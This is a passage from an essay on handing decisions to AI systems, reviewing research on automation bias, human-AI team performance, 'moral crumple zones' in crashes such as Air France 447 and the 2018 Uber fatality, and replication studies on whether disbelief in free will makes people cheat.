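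The evidence on passenger safety favours self-driving cars over human drivers, but it doesn't follow that courts or armies should also hand decisions to AI. People agree on what a crash is and can count crashes within days, whereas a wrongful prison sentence may take decades to come to light, if it ever does.

### Does a human overseer help?

One compromise is to let the machine decide and have a person check its decisions. This works only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a model gets 10 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong. A reviewer who approves everything corrects none of them. A reviewer who catches half of them but wrongly overrules 1% of the 990 correct decisions prevents 5 errors and adds about 10.

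People often give too much weight to a computer's advice, a tendency known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise gave partial protection in this study, although older research cited by Heller found that it gives none.

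Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a different pattern in 2024, when they asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more struck a better balance. Distrust can be just as deadly as overreliance. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, after disregarding data from their combat system showing that the plane was climbing, not diving.

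In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the humans were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. So a human check adds least when there is good reason to delegate. Heller also notes that operators question a machine less as it becomes more reliable. He would rather have people certify a weapon beforehand than supervise it in combat.

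Most of these experiments measured accuracy on routine tasks with no attempt at sabotage, so they don't show how often an overseer would notice that a whole fleet had begun to fail, or refuse to go along with a coup. They also don't show that all checking is futile. An organisation can add known errors to the queue, measure how many its reviewers catch, and give them more time if they catch too few. It can also have a reviewer reach her own verdict before she sees the machine's, so that her errors depend less on the machine's.

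A nominal overseer may even do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them badly prepared. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

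An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian who might cross its path, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Federal investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

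Vasquez might have braked in time if she had been watching. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires intervention, and Uber chose to rely on her to do so. Whatever she deserved, punishing her did little to change Uber's decisions. Keeping a person in the loop mainly to take the blame gives the public the impression of control without making the next crash less likely.

### Does belief in determinism make people behave worse?

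Officials who come to accept the argument from determinism might also take less care over the decisions they keep. A 2008 experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler suggests this. They had 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. One denied that people have free will, and the other didn't discuss it. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer which, because of a supposed glitch, would display each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear more often. In a second experiment, people who had read statements in favour of determinism paid themselves more money for answers that nobody checked.

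Later researchers have mostly failed to confirm this. In 2020, Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with 621 people, using both the original passage and a clearer one, and found no difference in cheating. But the passages hardly changed what people believed about free will, so the result shows that the method doesn't work and leaves open whether disbelief in free will is harmful. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect that year.

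In 2023, Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, published the best summary, a meta-analysis of 145 experiments. Arguments against free will slightly weakened people's belief in it. After correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that the weaker belief changed how people behaved.

Reading a page of Crick is a weak intervention, and no experiment has tested what would happen if a whole profession believed for years that its choices were no different from a program's. For now, there is little reason to keep the argument for determinism from officials in case it corrupts them. There is better reason to examine the tools they use to give instructions, because the dial reduced honesty from 95% to 15% without any mention of free will.
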